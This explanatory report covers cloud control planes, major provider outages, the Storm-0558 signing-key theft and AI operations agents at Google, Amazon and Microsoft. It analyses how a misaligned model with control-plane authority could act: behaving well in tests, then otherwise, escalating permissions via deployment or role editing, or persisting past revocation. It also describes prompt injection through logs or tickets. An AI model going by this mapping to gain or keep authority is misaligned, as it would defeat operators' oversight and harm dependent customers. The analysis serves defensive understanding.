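# AI agents in hyperscaler operations and control of the cloud control plane

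## Cloud control planes, reliability engineering and AI agents

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing from data centres around the world, and all three have begun using AI agents to help keep that infrastructure running. The agents diagnose failures, change configurations, deploy software and apply fixes. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend and would reject. Whether such a model could use this work to gain lasting control of a provider depends on how the infrastructure receives instructions and who can give them.

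### Creating a virtual machine

Customers of a hyperscaler, the industry's word for a provider of this size, usually rent virtual machines rather than whole physical computers. A virtual machine is a computer that exists as software, and several can share one physical server. When a customer requests one, a chain of systems must handle the request before the machine starts.

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, every such request goes to a single service, Azure Resource Manager. According to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, Resource Manager authenticates the request, which means establishing which account sent it, and passes it to the service responsible for that type of resource. Between those two steps, the system authorises the request by checking whether the account has permission to create a machine in this place. Without that permission, even a genuine request fails.

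The system then finds a physical host with spare capacity, allocates network interfaces, prepares a storage volume, generates credentials and adds the firewall rules that control which traffic may reach the machine, according to *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Once the machine is running, the customer logs in and uses it.

The control plane handles everything up to that point. It consists of the systems that create, configure, move, authorise and delete cloud resources. The data plane includes the running machine, the reads and writes to its disk, and the answers it sends to its users. Both terms come from network routers, where the control plane makes and distributes the rules that the data plane uses to move packets.

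AWS distinguishes control planes from data planes partly because control planes, with their workflows, business logic and databases, have more moving parts and so fail more often. When a control plane fails, machines that are already running should keep working, because the data plane keeps the state it last received. AWS's *Static stability* counts this property among the most important for resilience. This independence has limits. On 30 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a batch of automatic updates restarted many network gateways at about the same time, and they all requested their configuration from an overloaded control plane. Some lost their connections. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they fell back on the last good configuration they had stored.

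Permission in one plane also does not determine what an account can do in the other. Microsoft gives the example of a lock that prevents users from deleting a database. The lock applies only to the control plane, so a user who can query the database can still delete everything in it.

### The provider's side and the customer's side

Customers see only part of a cloud provider's control plane. A customer's request to Azure names a subscription, which contains that customer's resources and limits the customer's authority. The customer may be able to delete everything in the subscription, but has no control over other customers' machines or the physical server they share.

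The provider also runs its own systems, which decide where to place machines, replace failed hardware and update the underlying software. In Azure's early years, according to Microsoft, a program called Fabric Controller managed each cluster of about 1,000 servers. When it classified a server as failed, it restarted the affected virtual machines on healthy servers, without a request from customers and without any way for them to prevent it. Google's counterpart is Borg, which schedules and runs programs across Google's clusters. How much the provider operates depends on the product. A customer who rents a plain virtual machine manages the applications on it, whereas for a managed service such as S3, Amazon's storage service, AWS also operates the operating system and the platform.

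This division matters for AI agents because the hyperscalers both use them and sell them. An agent that a customer buys and connects to its own subscription can damage only that customer's resources, unless it also breaks the isolation between customers. But when a provider uses an agent on its own infrastructure, the agent works on systems that all customers depend on.

On either side, accounts, permissions and roles determine who may do what. An account is an identity that the system recognises, and it can stand for a person or a program. A permission allows one kind of action on some set of resources, such as reading a service's logs or restarting its servers. A role bundles permissions so that an administrator can grant or revoke all the access a job needs at once. Control-plane authority is the ability to have a control plane accept instructions that change something, within the scope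 that the account's roles allow. Agents fit the same scheme; Google, for example, gives its agents identities with roles and permissions.

According to Google (2024), members of a role in its production systems, the live systems that serve users, can read, write or delete the data that the role owns and run code with the role's authority. Google considers permanent membership of such roles a risk in itself, whether from accident or abuse. For services that use its stricter controls, it requires staff to request temporary membership, typically for less than a day.

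### Site reliability engineering

Site reliability engineers have traditionally held this kind of access. Google created the discipline more than 20 years ago, and *AI in SRE* (Malesevic and Heiser) credits it with keeping Search, Gmail, YouTube and Google Cloud available. Site reliability engineers write the software that operates a service, set numerical targets for its reliability, and take turns on call to respond to alerts.

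An Azure outage in February 2026 shows what the on-call part involves. On the evening of 2 February, a recurring workflow began disabling anonymous access to Microsoft-managed storage accounts as a security measure. A data synchronisation problem made it target the wrong accounts, including some that hold extensions, which are small programs that virtual machines download during setup. Customers in many regions could not create new virtual machines or enlarge existing groups of them.

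According to the final review in the *Azure status history*, the incident began at 18:03 UTC. Monitoring detected a growing number of control-plane failures in some regions at 18:29, but Microsoft did not connect the failures across regions until 19:46, and engineers did not come together to look for a way to resolve the incident until 20:10. At 21:15 they successfully tried a fix on a test instance, and at 21:18 they found the workflow and switched it off. From 21:50 they restored access to the affected accounts region by region.

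Engineers call a step like that a mitigation, meaning that it stops the harm whether or not anyone has repaired the cause. (Microsoft expected to fix the synchronisation problem in March.) Google Cloud has much the same priority. In its playbooks, it instructs responders to roll back a recent software release by default if they cannot rule it out as the cause of an incident.

In this case the mitigation caused a second outage. Once the extensions were available again, a large number of blocked operations resumed at once and overloaded the East US service that lets programs prove their identity to one another. Automatic retries added to the load, and automatic routing then sent the retries to West US, where the service failed in the same way. Engineers added capacity twice without success. They then took all traffic off the service, let it recover and brought the load back gradually. Normal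 operation returned at 06:05, twelve hours after the trouble began.

Microsoft publishes a preliminary written review after an outage, then a final one after an internal retrospective, generally within 14 days. The two can differ substantially. The preliminary review of this outage dated the first customer problems to 19:46, an hour and three quarters too late. The final version lists seven repairs, with target dates up to July 2026. Several of the repairs limit how fast automated systems may act or how far a failure can spread.

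### Automation before language models

Microsoft did not mention a language model in its account of that outage. The workflow was conventional automation, which hyperscalers relied on to run production long before anyone proposed using AI agents instead.

Until about 2014, Google's teams changed most services through hand-made sequences of pushes and occasional manual steps, which became unmanageable as the number of services grew. Its engineers then built two systems that work from a description of the desired result. In the first, Prodspec, teams specify which programs should run in which clusters, in which version and with which database layout. The second, Annealing, repeatedly compares that intended state with the actual one and makes the necessary changes when it is safe to do so. Palatin and Beyer report in *Prodspec and Annealing* that this approach came to cover a large part of Google's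 production and makes hundreds of changes per second, and that a single change may replace a whole running program across a cluster.

That rate does not directly show what proportion of changes people still made by hand. But even 100 changes a second comes to more than eight million a day, so software must already have been making most of Google's production changes, at least by count.

Google also wrote the preference for automation into a policy called Zero Touch Prod. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk, states that every change in production must be made by automation, validated beforehand by software, or made through an audited "break-glass" mechanism, meaning emergency access that leaves a record. The rule is meant to prevent three kinds of incident. In the first, an engineer mistypes the name of a cluster and shuts down the wrong one. In the second, a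 malicious engineer, or someone with stolen credentials, brings a service down on purpose. In the third, an engineer writes a quick script to delete old data, nobody reviews it, and a misplaced wildcard applies it to every machine.

Part of the case for Zero Touch Prod was that the risk of a major outage grows with the number of people who have access. A healthy on-call rota needs about 14 people, so 100 services need 1,400, all with potentially dangerous access. If we assume, for illustration, that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.4%, for one team and 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%, for all 1,400 people. Its proponents also studied a sample of incident reviews and estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of relevant outages.

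Google's 2024 description still presents the rule as a goal for production as a whole, with the strictest controls in place on its most sensitive services and others to follow. The policy rests on a view of automation set out by Czapiński and Wolafka, who conceded that automation makes mistakes too but argued that these are easier to deal with, since a team has to fix a program only once while people come and go. That may well be right over the years, but the Azure outage complicates it, because a faulty program can make the same mistake in every region before anyone has worked out what is happening.

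### What an agent adds

Conventional automation follows steps, or works towards a state, that somebody specified in advance. An operations agent uses a language model to investigate or change running infrastructure through tools, and it chooses its own steps. It receives an alert, decides which logs to read, guesses the cause, tests that guess, drops it if the evidence points elsewhere, and chooses an action. Google's AI Operator works roughly this way. People decide which tools the agent has and what it may do with them, but the agent may take different steps if it runs again on the same alert. Malesevic and Heiser call Google's AI-based systems "very powerful and not always deterministic".

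They also write that processes conventional software already automates successfully need not change. So agents are mostly taking over work that was left to people. In the Azure case, that would be the work between 18:29 and 21:18: noticing that scattered failures were related, finding the workflow responsible and choosing a remedy. *AI in SRE*, a longer paper from Google by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, argues that modern services have become too complex for deterministic automation to handle fully.

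Agents therefore fit awkwardly under Zero Touch Prod. An agent's changes are "made by automation (no humans)", the first kind of change the rule allows. But the rule was written when automation meant a program whose steps engineers could read and correct before it ran. An agent has some of the same freedom to choose what to do as the engineers whose direct access the policy was meant to remove.

An agent can also fail in more ways than a script can. For example, during an incident it might take a healthy cluster out of service and make the outage worse.

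The agent may have misread a graph. In that case the model is faulty but was working towards the result its operators wanted. Such mistakes can be frequent and expensive. However, the agent makes them without looking for gaps in the safety checks, and engineers can hope to find them by testing it on past incidents.

Or an attacker may have planted text in a log or support ticket, and the model treated it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model has then been hijacked, and its action serves the attacker's aim. Defenders can look for the point of entry and close it.

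The remaining possibility is that the model read the graph correctly, nobody interfered, and removing the cluster served an aim that the model acquired in training and its developers never intended. Such a model is misaligned. "Aim" here means only that the model's actions tend towards some outcome across many different circumstances, and does not imply consciousness or malice. Testing is less informative in this case, because if good behaviour in tests leads to wider access, a sufficiently capable misaligned model could behave well in every test and act differently later. There would also be no point of entry to close.

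These categories can overlap. An attacker who tampers with a model's training, for example, could leave it with lasting aims of its own. An investigator might also be unable to tell from a record of the action alone which of these had happened. Each still has to be established with different evidence. A history of agents making blunders is weak evidence about whether any model has unintended aims, and so is a successful prompt injection.

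Papapanagiotou and colleagues name erroneous actions and prompt injection among the risks of putting AI into production, but their list of key challenges does not include a model with unintended aims. Some of Google's controls would still constrain such a model, because a limit on how many clusters can go out of service at once applies regardless of the reason for the request. In earlier thinking, the closest parallel to such a model is Czapiński and Wolafka's malicious engineer, who knows how to run a service and therefore how to bring it down.

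## What control-plane authority allows and where it stops

Permission to restart one server and permission to delete every database in Europe are both control-plane authority, because in each case a control plane will accept the holder's instruction to change something. They differ in which actions the holder can take, on which resources and for how long, and in whether the holder can give authority to others.

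### Four dimensions of authority

Some control-plane actions, such as adding servers to a busy service, are easy to reverse, but deleting a storage volume together with its backups is not. A few permissions are much broader than they look. The main example is permission to deploy software, because anyone who can change what a program does can, in effect, do whatever the program is allowed to do.

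A permission can cover a single machine, one customer's subscription, a region or the provider's whole fleet. It can also affect resources outside its formal scope. For example, permission to edit one table of settings covers only that table, but edits to it affect every machine that reads its settings from there.

Authority can be permanent or temporary, as with Google's short-term role memberships. A short grant limits when the holder can act, but the effects may last much longer. In an hour, the holder can permanently delete a database or create an account that still works a year later.

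That second possibility depends on whether the holder can grant authority. An account that can only restart servers can't expand its own permissions, but one that can edit roles can give itself a permission it lacks and then use it. To work out what such an account can do, security engineers start with its current permissions, add any it could grant itself or obtain by acting as another account, and repeat until they find no more. Suppose an account may deploy software to one build server, and that server may publish releases to every cluster. The account has direct access to only one machine, but it could use that machine to change every cluster unless a person or an automated system checks the releases first.

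### Data access, customer accounts, buildings and ownership

People sometimes use "control of the cloud" for several other kinds of power, including access to customer data. An intruder who can read a company's stored mail may be unable to start or stop a single machine, and an engineer who can shut down a whole cluster may be unable to read what customers keep on it.

The administrator of a customer's account has control-plane authority only inside that account. This authority often includes the right to appoint other administrators, but the provider can suspend the whole account.

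Technicians in a data centre have physical control. They can cut the power or pull out a cable regardless of permissions, but this does not let them make the control plane accept an instruction. Ownership is also separate from control-plane authority. A company's directors can order a change to its infrastructure but usually could not make it themselves, while the engineer on call can make the change and may own no shares. In a dispute, ownership and employment determine who has the right to withdraw access, and control-plane authority affects who is able to. A model that acquired a great deal of control-plane authority would not thereby gain ownership or physical control.

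### Google, June 2025

Operators' outage reports provide the best public measure of how far one instruction can reach. They cover accidents in detail but seldom list who held which permission. According to the operators, the three outages described here began with ordinary automation, data or maintenance, without an attacker.

Google's largest recent outage began on 12 June 2025. Pingoru, a site that tracks outages, reproduces Google's updates and final report in *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). Every request to a Google Cloud API has to pass checks, such as whether the customer is within its quota. A program called Service Control makes these checks in each region, using policies stored in a regional database.

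On 29 May, Google added a quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The gradual release did not expose a fault in the new code, because the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Google's first analysis described it as an invalid automated quota update. Google replicates quota policies worldwide almost instantly, so within seconds Service Control was reading the blank fields in every region and repeatedly crashing and restarting.

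Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new code had an off switch, which they finished rolling out within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google put the main disruption at three hours, although the last affected product, a service for running AI models, took about seven and a half hours to recover. GitLab, a software company and Google customer, gave the incident its highest severity rating and recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes of impact in its *Incident Review*.

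The authority behind this outage allowed only one action, writing one type of record. But the record went to every region, and a fault in the program that read it caused customers' requests to fail worldwide. Virtual machines that were already running kept running.

The ability to write quota policies does not by itself let someone run Google Cloud. The bad record that caused the outage could not move a customer's data or give anyone a new role. During the outage, the control plane rejected legitimate requests and would have rejected an intruder's too, so the system was harder for anyone to direct. A single instruction can break a service if its effect is bad enough, but controlling the service requires getting many chosen instructions accepted while the operators are trying to undo them.

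One of Google's planned repairs is to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through if a check stops working. That seems sensible for a quota check, since the worst result is that some customers use too much. The same design would be dangerous in a permissions check, because anyone able to crash the check could then get past it.

### AWS, October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an AWS outage in Northern Virginia lasted about fourteen and a half hours. It began in the Domain Name System, or DNS, which translates names into machines' network addresses. AWS automatically updates the hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use.

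AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes a program called the Planner, which regularly writes a new plan stating which machines should receive traffic, and another called the Enactor, which applies it. Three Enactors run independently for reliability. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

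That night, one Enactor had passed this check and then fell far behind. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and began deleting plans that were long out of date. At that moment the slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to correct them by hand.

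Engineers identified DNS as the source within 50 minutes and restored all the records by 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure, but most of the outage came after that. Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines, tracks its physical servers through leases that it must renew every few minutes, and renewal depends on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB returned, EC2's management system tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the management system, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. A backlog in network configuration then made some healthy machines appear faulty to the load balancers, which distribute traffic, and the load balancers took those machines out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36.

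The two Enactors had authority over only one service's DNS records, but the failure also affected new virtual machines, call centres and customers' ability to open support cases. The number of services and customers affected by an outage is therefore better evidence of how services depend on one another than of what the component at fault was allowed to do. AWS reported that virtual machines launched before the event kept running throughout.

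Afterward, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. People could easily withdraw the automation's authority once they knew they should, and the programs had no tendency to prevent it.

### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is still the clearest case of engineers losing the tools they needed for a repair. It is an older case, though, and the company runs its data centres mainly for its own services and has almost no cloud customers.

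According to Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), the system that manages capacity on its backbone, the network that connects its data centres, triggered the outage. Richard (2022) explained in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that commands from routine maintenance changed the configuration of the backbone routers and cut traffic between the data centres. Facebook had a tool for stopping such commands, but it contained a bug. The company has not disclosed the commands or the bug, and when *Communications of the ACM* asked about the tool, a spokesman referred the magazine to the company's blog post.

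Facebook's DNS servers withdraw their routes from the internet when they lose contact with the data centres, and all of them now did so at once. The servers still worked, but nobody could reach them, and many of the engineers' internal tools stopped working because they relied on the same DNS service. Facebook reported that its out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies, was also down, so it had to send engineers into the buildings.

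The outage lasted more than six hours. Meta engineers reported in @Scale (2023) that responders could not use any internal system during that time, including the monitoring that would have shown them what was wrong. When the backbone returned, tens of thousands of engineers and thousands of reconnecting systems sent requests to the monitoring systems at the same time.

Here a mistake did take away the legitimate operators' ability to give instructions remotely, but nobody else gained that ability, and physical access was enough to restore it. The later outages involved milder versions of the same problem. In October 2025, AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before it could continue the recovery. In June 2025, Google posted its first public notice of the outage about an hour late because the outage had also taken down its status page.

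### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In 2023, by contrast, a hacking group called Storm-0558 deliberately used stolen authority to read the mail of senior American officials. Several sources link the group to the Chinese state. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructs how the group did it.

Online services use tokens so that users don't have to enter a password at every step. When a user logs in, an identity system creates a token identifying the user and signs it with a secret key. A mail service, for example, verifies the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who obtains the key can therefore create a valid token for any user without knowing a password. In the terms used above, a signing key gives its holder the ability to grant authority, but only on systems that accept tokens signed with that key.

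Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have opened company or government mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place and had not adequately updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart, so the business mail service accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The Board concluded that the key and this flaw together gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service.

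The group used it against 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. Its security staff noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the next day received several alerts from a rule the department had written for a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service.

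By then the key should have been out of use for more than two years. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand and had planned to retire this one in March 2021. It delayed the retirement, and later that year it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether because the manual process had contributed to a major outage. This protected the service from another such outage but left the old key, and the authority it carried, valid. Microsoft also had no alert for keys that were too old.

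Microsoft's withdrawal of the key seems to have worked. The Board dates it to 24 June, 40 days after the first known access, which fits a little awkwardly with its statement that Microsoft discovered the forged tokens on about 26 June. Almost immediately after the key was invalidated, the group began phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which it would hardly have needed to do if its tokens had still worked.

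All the forged tokens depended on one key and stopped working when it was invalidated. If the group had used its access to create ordinary accounts with their own passwords and roles, invalidating the key would have left those accounts in place. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had entered the identity system itself. As far as anyone has established, the group only read mail and did not start, stop or reconfigure Microsoft's machines.

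That qualification is needed because the evidence is thin. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, but by the end of the review it still could not say how or when the theft happened because it lacked the necessary logs. The Board also left open whether the group had taken other keys. Wiz, a cloud security company, separately concluded that the stolen key could have signed tokens for many more applications than Microsoft first reported. The case shows that a single secret can open accounts across a whole service for weeks without the provider noticing. It provides much less evidence about whether a thief could have gone on to reach the control plane.

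### Regions and running services

Providers build barriers into their clouds that limit failures or keep their own staff out. They divide the infrastructure into regions, and the regions into zones with separate buildings and power, so that a failure in one place need not affect the others. Between August 2019 and October 2025, AWS published seven summaries of major events, each with a single region in its title, which in five cases was Northern Virginia.

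The separation is slightly weaker than the titles suggest. For about an hour and a half during the October 2025 outage, customers of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, could not use one common type of login to run queries in any region, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Customers in other regions also had trouble signing in to the AWS console.

In a more recent example from London, Google Cloud (2026) reports that a fault in an underground cable cut power to a data centre on 20 October 2026 while its other main supply was out of use for repairs. The backup generators did not start because their controller measured a voltage on the disconnected supply and treated that supply as available. The batteries ran out after a few minutes. Only one of the region's three zones lost power, but some of the region's control-plane systems sent requests to components in that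 zone and waited for replies. The work that moved to the other two zones also exceeded their spare capacity. The disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

Regional isolation protects better against accidents than against a holder of broad credentials. A faulty update may stop at a region's edge, but someone whose account is valid in 30 regions can send the same instruction to each of them. For example, AWS staff were able to disable the DNS automation everywhere.

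The data plane's independence has a similar limit. Existing machines are meant to survive the loss of the control plane, and in the 2025 outages customers' running machines did, through three hours of trouble at Google and fourteen and a half at AWS. But this independence does not protect a machine when a working control plane sends an authorised instruction to delete it. It also weakens the longer an outage lasts. In October 2025, some Redshift clusters stopped answering queries because their credentials expired, and the automation that should have replaced their machines could not launch new ones.

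### Keeping operators away from data

On most current AWS servers, dedicated chips and a small piece of software, together known as the Nitro System, divide the physical machine among customers. AWS designed it without any way for its staff to log in to the server or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Operators use a fixed set of authenticated, logged administrative commands, none of which returns customer data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine those claims. A design review cannot establish that every server follows the design, but a technical restriction is stronger than a policy forbidding employees to look at customer data.

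Operators can still shut the virtual machine down. AWS also writes and updates the Nitro software, so the barrier holds against anyone who cannot change that software but offers less protection against someone who could get an altered version signed and distributed.

Confidential computing reduces this reliance on the provider. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the provider's software on the same server can read only encrypted data. The chip can also produce a signed record of the software it started. The customer compares this record with the expected version and releases passwords or data only if the two match. This procedure, called attestation, moves much of the customer's trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer.

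Confidential computing also has weaknesses, especially against people with access to the hardware. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000, placed between the processor and memory, to extract secrets from current Intel and AMD chips. A technician at the server might be able to do this, but an operator who works only through software could not.

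Customers can also hold their own encryption keys. With the external key services that AWS and Google offer, the key stays on equipment outside the provider's cloud, and the provider must send that equipment a request each time it needs to unlock stored data. If the customer refuses, the data become unreadable, even to someone with full authority over the provider's storage. But programs generally need readable data, so protecting data in use requires an additional measure such as confidential computing. If the customer's key equipment fails, the customer also loses access.

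These three measures can prevent a holder of control-plane authority from reading or quietly altering a customer's data, but they do not stop that holder from making a service unavailable by deleting the machines or cutting them off from the network. A misaligned model with this authority would therefore face stronger technical barriers around customers' secrets than around the operation of the infrastructure.

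### Pulling the plug

Physical disconnection works regardless of what any account is permitted to do. Pingoru's *Google cloud incident* (2025), which reproduces Google's report, describes an accidental case on 18 July 2025. During a planned hardware replacement in one of Google's American regions, someone mistakenly disconnected the active network switch that served the control plane. Services had delays and errors for up to 1 hour and 57 minutes.

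Doing the same deliberately across a whole provider would be far harder. Staff would have to know which connections mattered in many buildings and agree to cut off the customers who depended on them. Restarting is also slow. In London, the site team found that the controller blocked a remote switch to another supply, so they moved the building to the standby supply themselves. Power began to return less than an hour after the batteries had run out, but most of the disruption came after that, largely because storage devices that had lost power without warning needed a long recovery before engineers could safely put customers' work back on them.

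People with access to the buildings can almost certainly stop a particular machine. It is less certain that they could stop the right machines early enough, or that they would accept the damage doing so would cause.

### Dependence on three providers

That damage would be large because so many services depend on a few companies. By industry estimates, Amazon received about 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, Microsoft about 20% and Google about 13%, or about 62% together. These shares may have changed since, as the market has grown quickly. Observer reported that AWS sold $46 billion of cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, 39.3% more than a year earlier.

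Market share is a rough guide to what control of a provider would be worth. It measures spending, so a hospital's patient records and an archive of holiday photographs count equally if they cost the same to store. It also excludes services a provider runs for itself, such as Google Search, and does not measure how many customers could move elsewhere at short notice. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that some entire countries now rely on cloud infrastructure for critical operations, and that an attacker who compromises a provider can quickly position itself to compromise the provider's customers.

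AI developers are among those customers. Anthropic trains and serves its Claude models on Amazon's and Google's chips, and in November 2025 it committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure. The same month, OpenAI, which had relied mainly on Azure for years, signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with AWS. Google trains its Gemini models on its own infrastructure, so it is both developer and provider. Amazon's Bedrock service resells access to models from several companies and added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026.

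Developers depend on the three to different degrees. Meta has large data centres of its own, and OpenAI also buys capacity from other suppliers, including Oracle. Using several providers reduces the harm any one of them can do to a developer's service. It does less for secrecy, because each provider that serves a model needs a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and each additional copy needs protection.

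Cloud providers also depend on AI models, because they use them in their own support and operations. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that all its Gemini models share. Google Cloud reported that customers who used Gemini through its cloud platform received errors from every available model for 1 hour and 58 minutes, mainly in the United States and on the global endpoint. The fault also affected the AI agent that answers Google Cloud's support requests. An agent built on such a model could become unavailable during an outage that engineers want it to diagnose.

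## Operations agents in use at Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google has published the most detailed account of AI agents that work on a provider's own systems. Amazon sells an operations agent that it also uses internally, and has released a few figures about that internal use. Microsoft sells one for customers' Azure resources. Almost all the evidence about how well these agents work comes from the companies that built them or from customers those companies chose to quote.

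### Google's AI Operator

AI Operator responds first to alerts on Google's own production systems, a job otherwise done by the on-call engineer. For each alert, it starts several investigations in parallel. It may read logs, check the state of the affected service and inspect related programs, and it can start more agents to examine one part of the problem in detail. Google gives it examples of how experienced engineers investigated similar incidents. It can also use playbooks, findings from conventional monitoring tools and instructions for particular kinds of mitigation.

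The agent forms and tests hypotheses about the cause, then selects a mitigation. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an engineer must approve the mitigation for critical operations, but AI Operator carries it out without approval for minor incidents. In both cases, a separate system called Actus checks the request before anything changes.

AI Operator then waits for a set time to see whether the alert clears. If it does, the agent stops; otherwise, it investigates again and chooses a new mitigation. For example, it might attribute errors to that afternoon's release, roll the release back, find that the errors continue, and look for another cause. When it cannot identify the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it hands over to an engineer and posts the whole investigation in Google's incident tool. Engineers can also read its reasoning as it works, comment on a step or redirect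 it.

Google reports that AI Operator has "successfully run across thousands of incidents", but this does not establish how many of them the agent resolved. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give a success rate, define a minor incident, or say what share of mitigations ran without approval or how many actions made things worse. They describe one failure, in which the agent misdiagnosed the cause and did not mitigate the incident. A second language model, which Google uses as a grader, then wrote a critique and filed a bug with a plan for improving AI Operator.

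The company almost certainly has better numbers than these, because it tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and conventional software grades the final answer strictly, so an agent that proposes "a rollback" gets no credit unless it names the exact program and version in the reference answer. The best reference answers come from engineers. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, the system suggests a structured description of what the engineer did, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. Software labels other incidents, and experts review a sample to measure how reliable those labels are.

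This test is stricter than checking whether an alert cleared, since some faults go away without help. But it uses the human response as the correct answer, so an agent would fail if it found a different but equally good mitigation and pass if it copied an engineer's poor choice.

### Google's time savings

The two results Google has published concern tools that help engineers, so neither measures what happens when AI Operator acts alone. The first tool, Incident Hypothesis, gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and steps for checking it. Google reports that the tool reduced the mean time to mitigation by 10% in an A/B test.

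The second tool builds a dashboard for each incident, showing the relevant measurements, similar past incidents and extracts from the playbook. Product teams have added more than a hundred troubleshooters that check for particular symptoms in parallel. Google says these dashboards have cut mean time to mitigation by roughly 44%.

The 10% figure is better supported than the 44%, which applies only to "supported incidents" and for which Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not describe a controlled comparison. The two figures therefore don't show that the dashboards are four times as useful. Teams probably wrote troubleshooters first for the kinds of failure they already understood, which may also be the easiest to handle faster. Google adds that machine learning increased the number of anomalies the dashboards found by 195%, but this helps only if enough of those anomalies matter.

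Several of Google's other agents cannot change production. AI Alert has read-only access and, when an alert fires, spends about two minutes collecting logs, recent changes and similar incidents. Detectr reads support tickets, forums and social media for signs of outages that ordinary monitoring has missed. Google says earlier detection by Detectr has reduced the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total.

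An agent without write access can still influence a change. AI Alert's findings can go to AI Operator as well as to people. According to Malesevic and Heiser, Google also has agents that revise playbooks after incidents and write new ones. AI Operator consults playbooks, so a mistake in one could affect many later responses, although engineers could inspect and correct the text.

### A simulated outage on the command line

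Google's engineers also work with agents interactively, by typing requests into a command-line tool that runs on Gemini. A framework called the Production Agent, or ProdAgent, lets Gemini use Google's internal tools to search logs, query monitoring data, inspect running programs and propose changes such as moving traffic away from a cluster.

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) demonstrates the tool on a "real (simulated) outage". An engineer receives an alert, and Gemini fetches the details, looks for measurements that changed together and analyses the logs. It must choose from a closed set of standard mitigations, including restarting a program, rolling back a release, adding capacity and moving traffic. Gemini recommends a restart, and the engineer approves it.

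The restart fails. Gemini then detects that the engineer's program is the only one failing in its cluster, which suggests that the fault lies in the program or its configuration rather than in the cluster. The engineer tells Gemini which folder of source code to examine, and in under two minutes it finds a logic error in a recent configuration change. Gemini writes a change that reverses the faulty one and adds a safeguard. The engineer reviews and submits the new change, and Google's normal automation rolls it out. Afterward, Gemini drafts the incident review and files the follow-up tasks.

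This explains how the parts fit together, and the failed restart makes it more useful than most product demonstrations. But the speed of a simulated investigation is poor evidence of how the tool performs in a real one, where the cause may be several interacting faults and the engineer may not know which folder to suggest. (The alert arrives at 11 in the morning at the start of the walkthrough and has become a 3 a.m. alert by the conclusion.)

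Carlesso and Medrano Llamas also want to use the finished incident reviews as training data, so that each investigation improves the next. A model would then learn partly from reviews that an earlier model drafted, and the results will depend on how carefully engineers correct the drafts.

### AWS DevOps Agent

Amazon announced AWS DevOps Agent in December 2025, together with a coding agent and a security agent, in *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025). After a public preview, it became generally available on 31 March 2026, according to AWS (2026). The product works on customers' resources.

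A customer gives the agent access to one or more cloud accounts, and it maps the applications in them and their connections. The customer can also connect monitoring tools and code repositories, including ones outside AWS. When an alarm goes off, the agent reads the measurements and logs, looks for recent deployments that might explain the problem, and reports a likely cause. It then writes a mitigation plan with steps to take and ways to check that they worked.

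At first, the agent could investigate on its own, but an engineer or another program had to carry out the plan. AWS has described one such arrangement, in which DevOps Agent passes its findings to Kiro CLI, a coding tool that helps turn them into a deployed fix.

That changed on 25 August 2026, when AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform, according to *What's new*, the change log in the agent's user guide. Read-only actions are available by default, but actions that create or modify something are off until the customer enables them, and each one then needs an operator's approval. DevOps Agent can therefore now execute changes, so descriptions from its first months of general availability understate what it can do.

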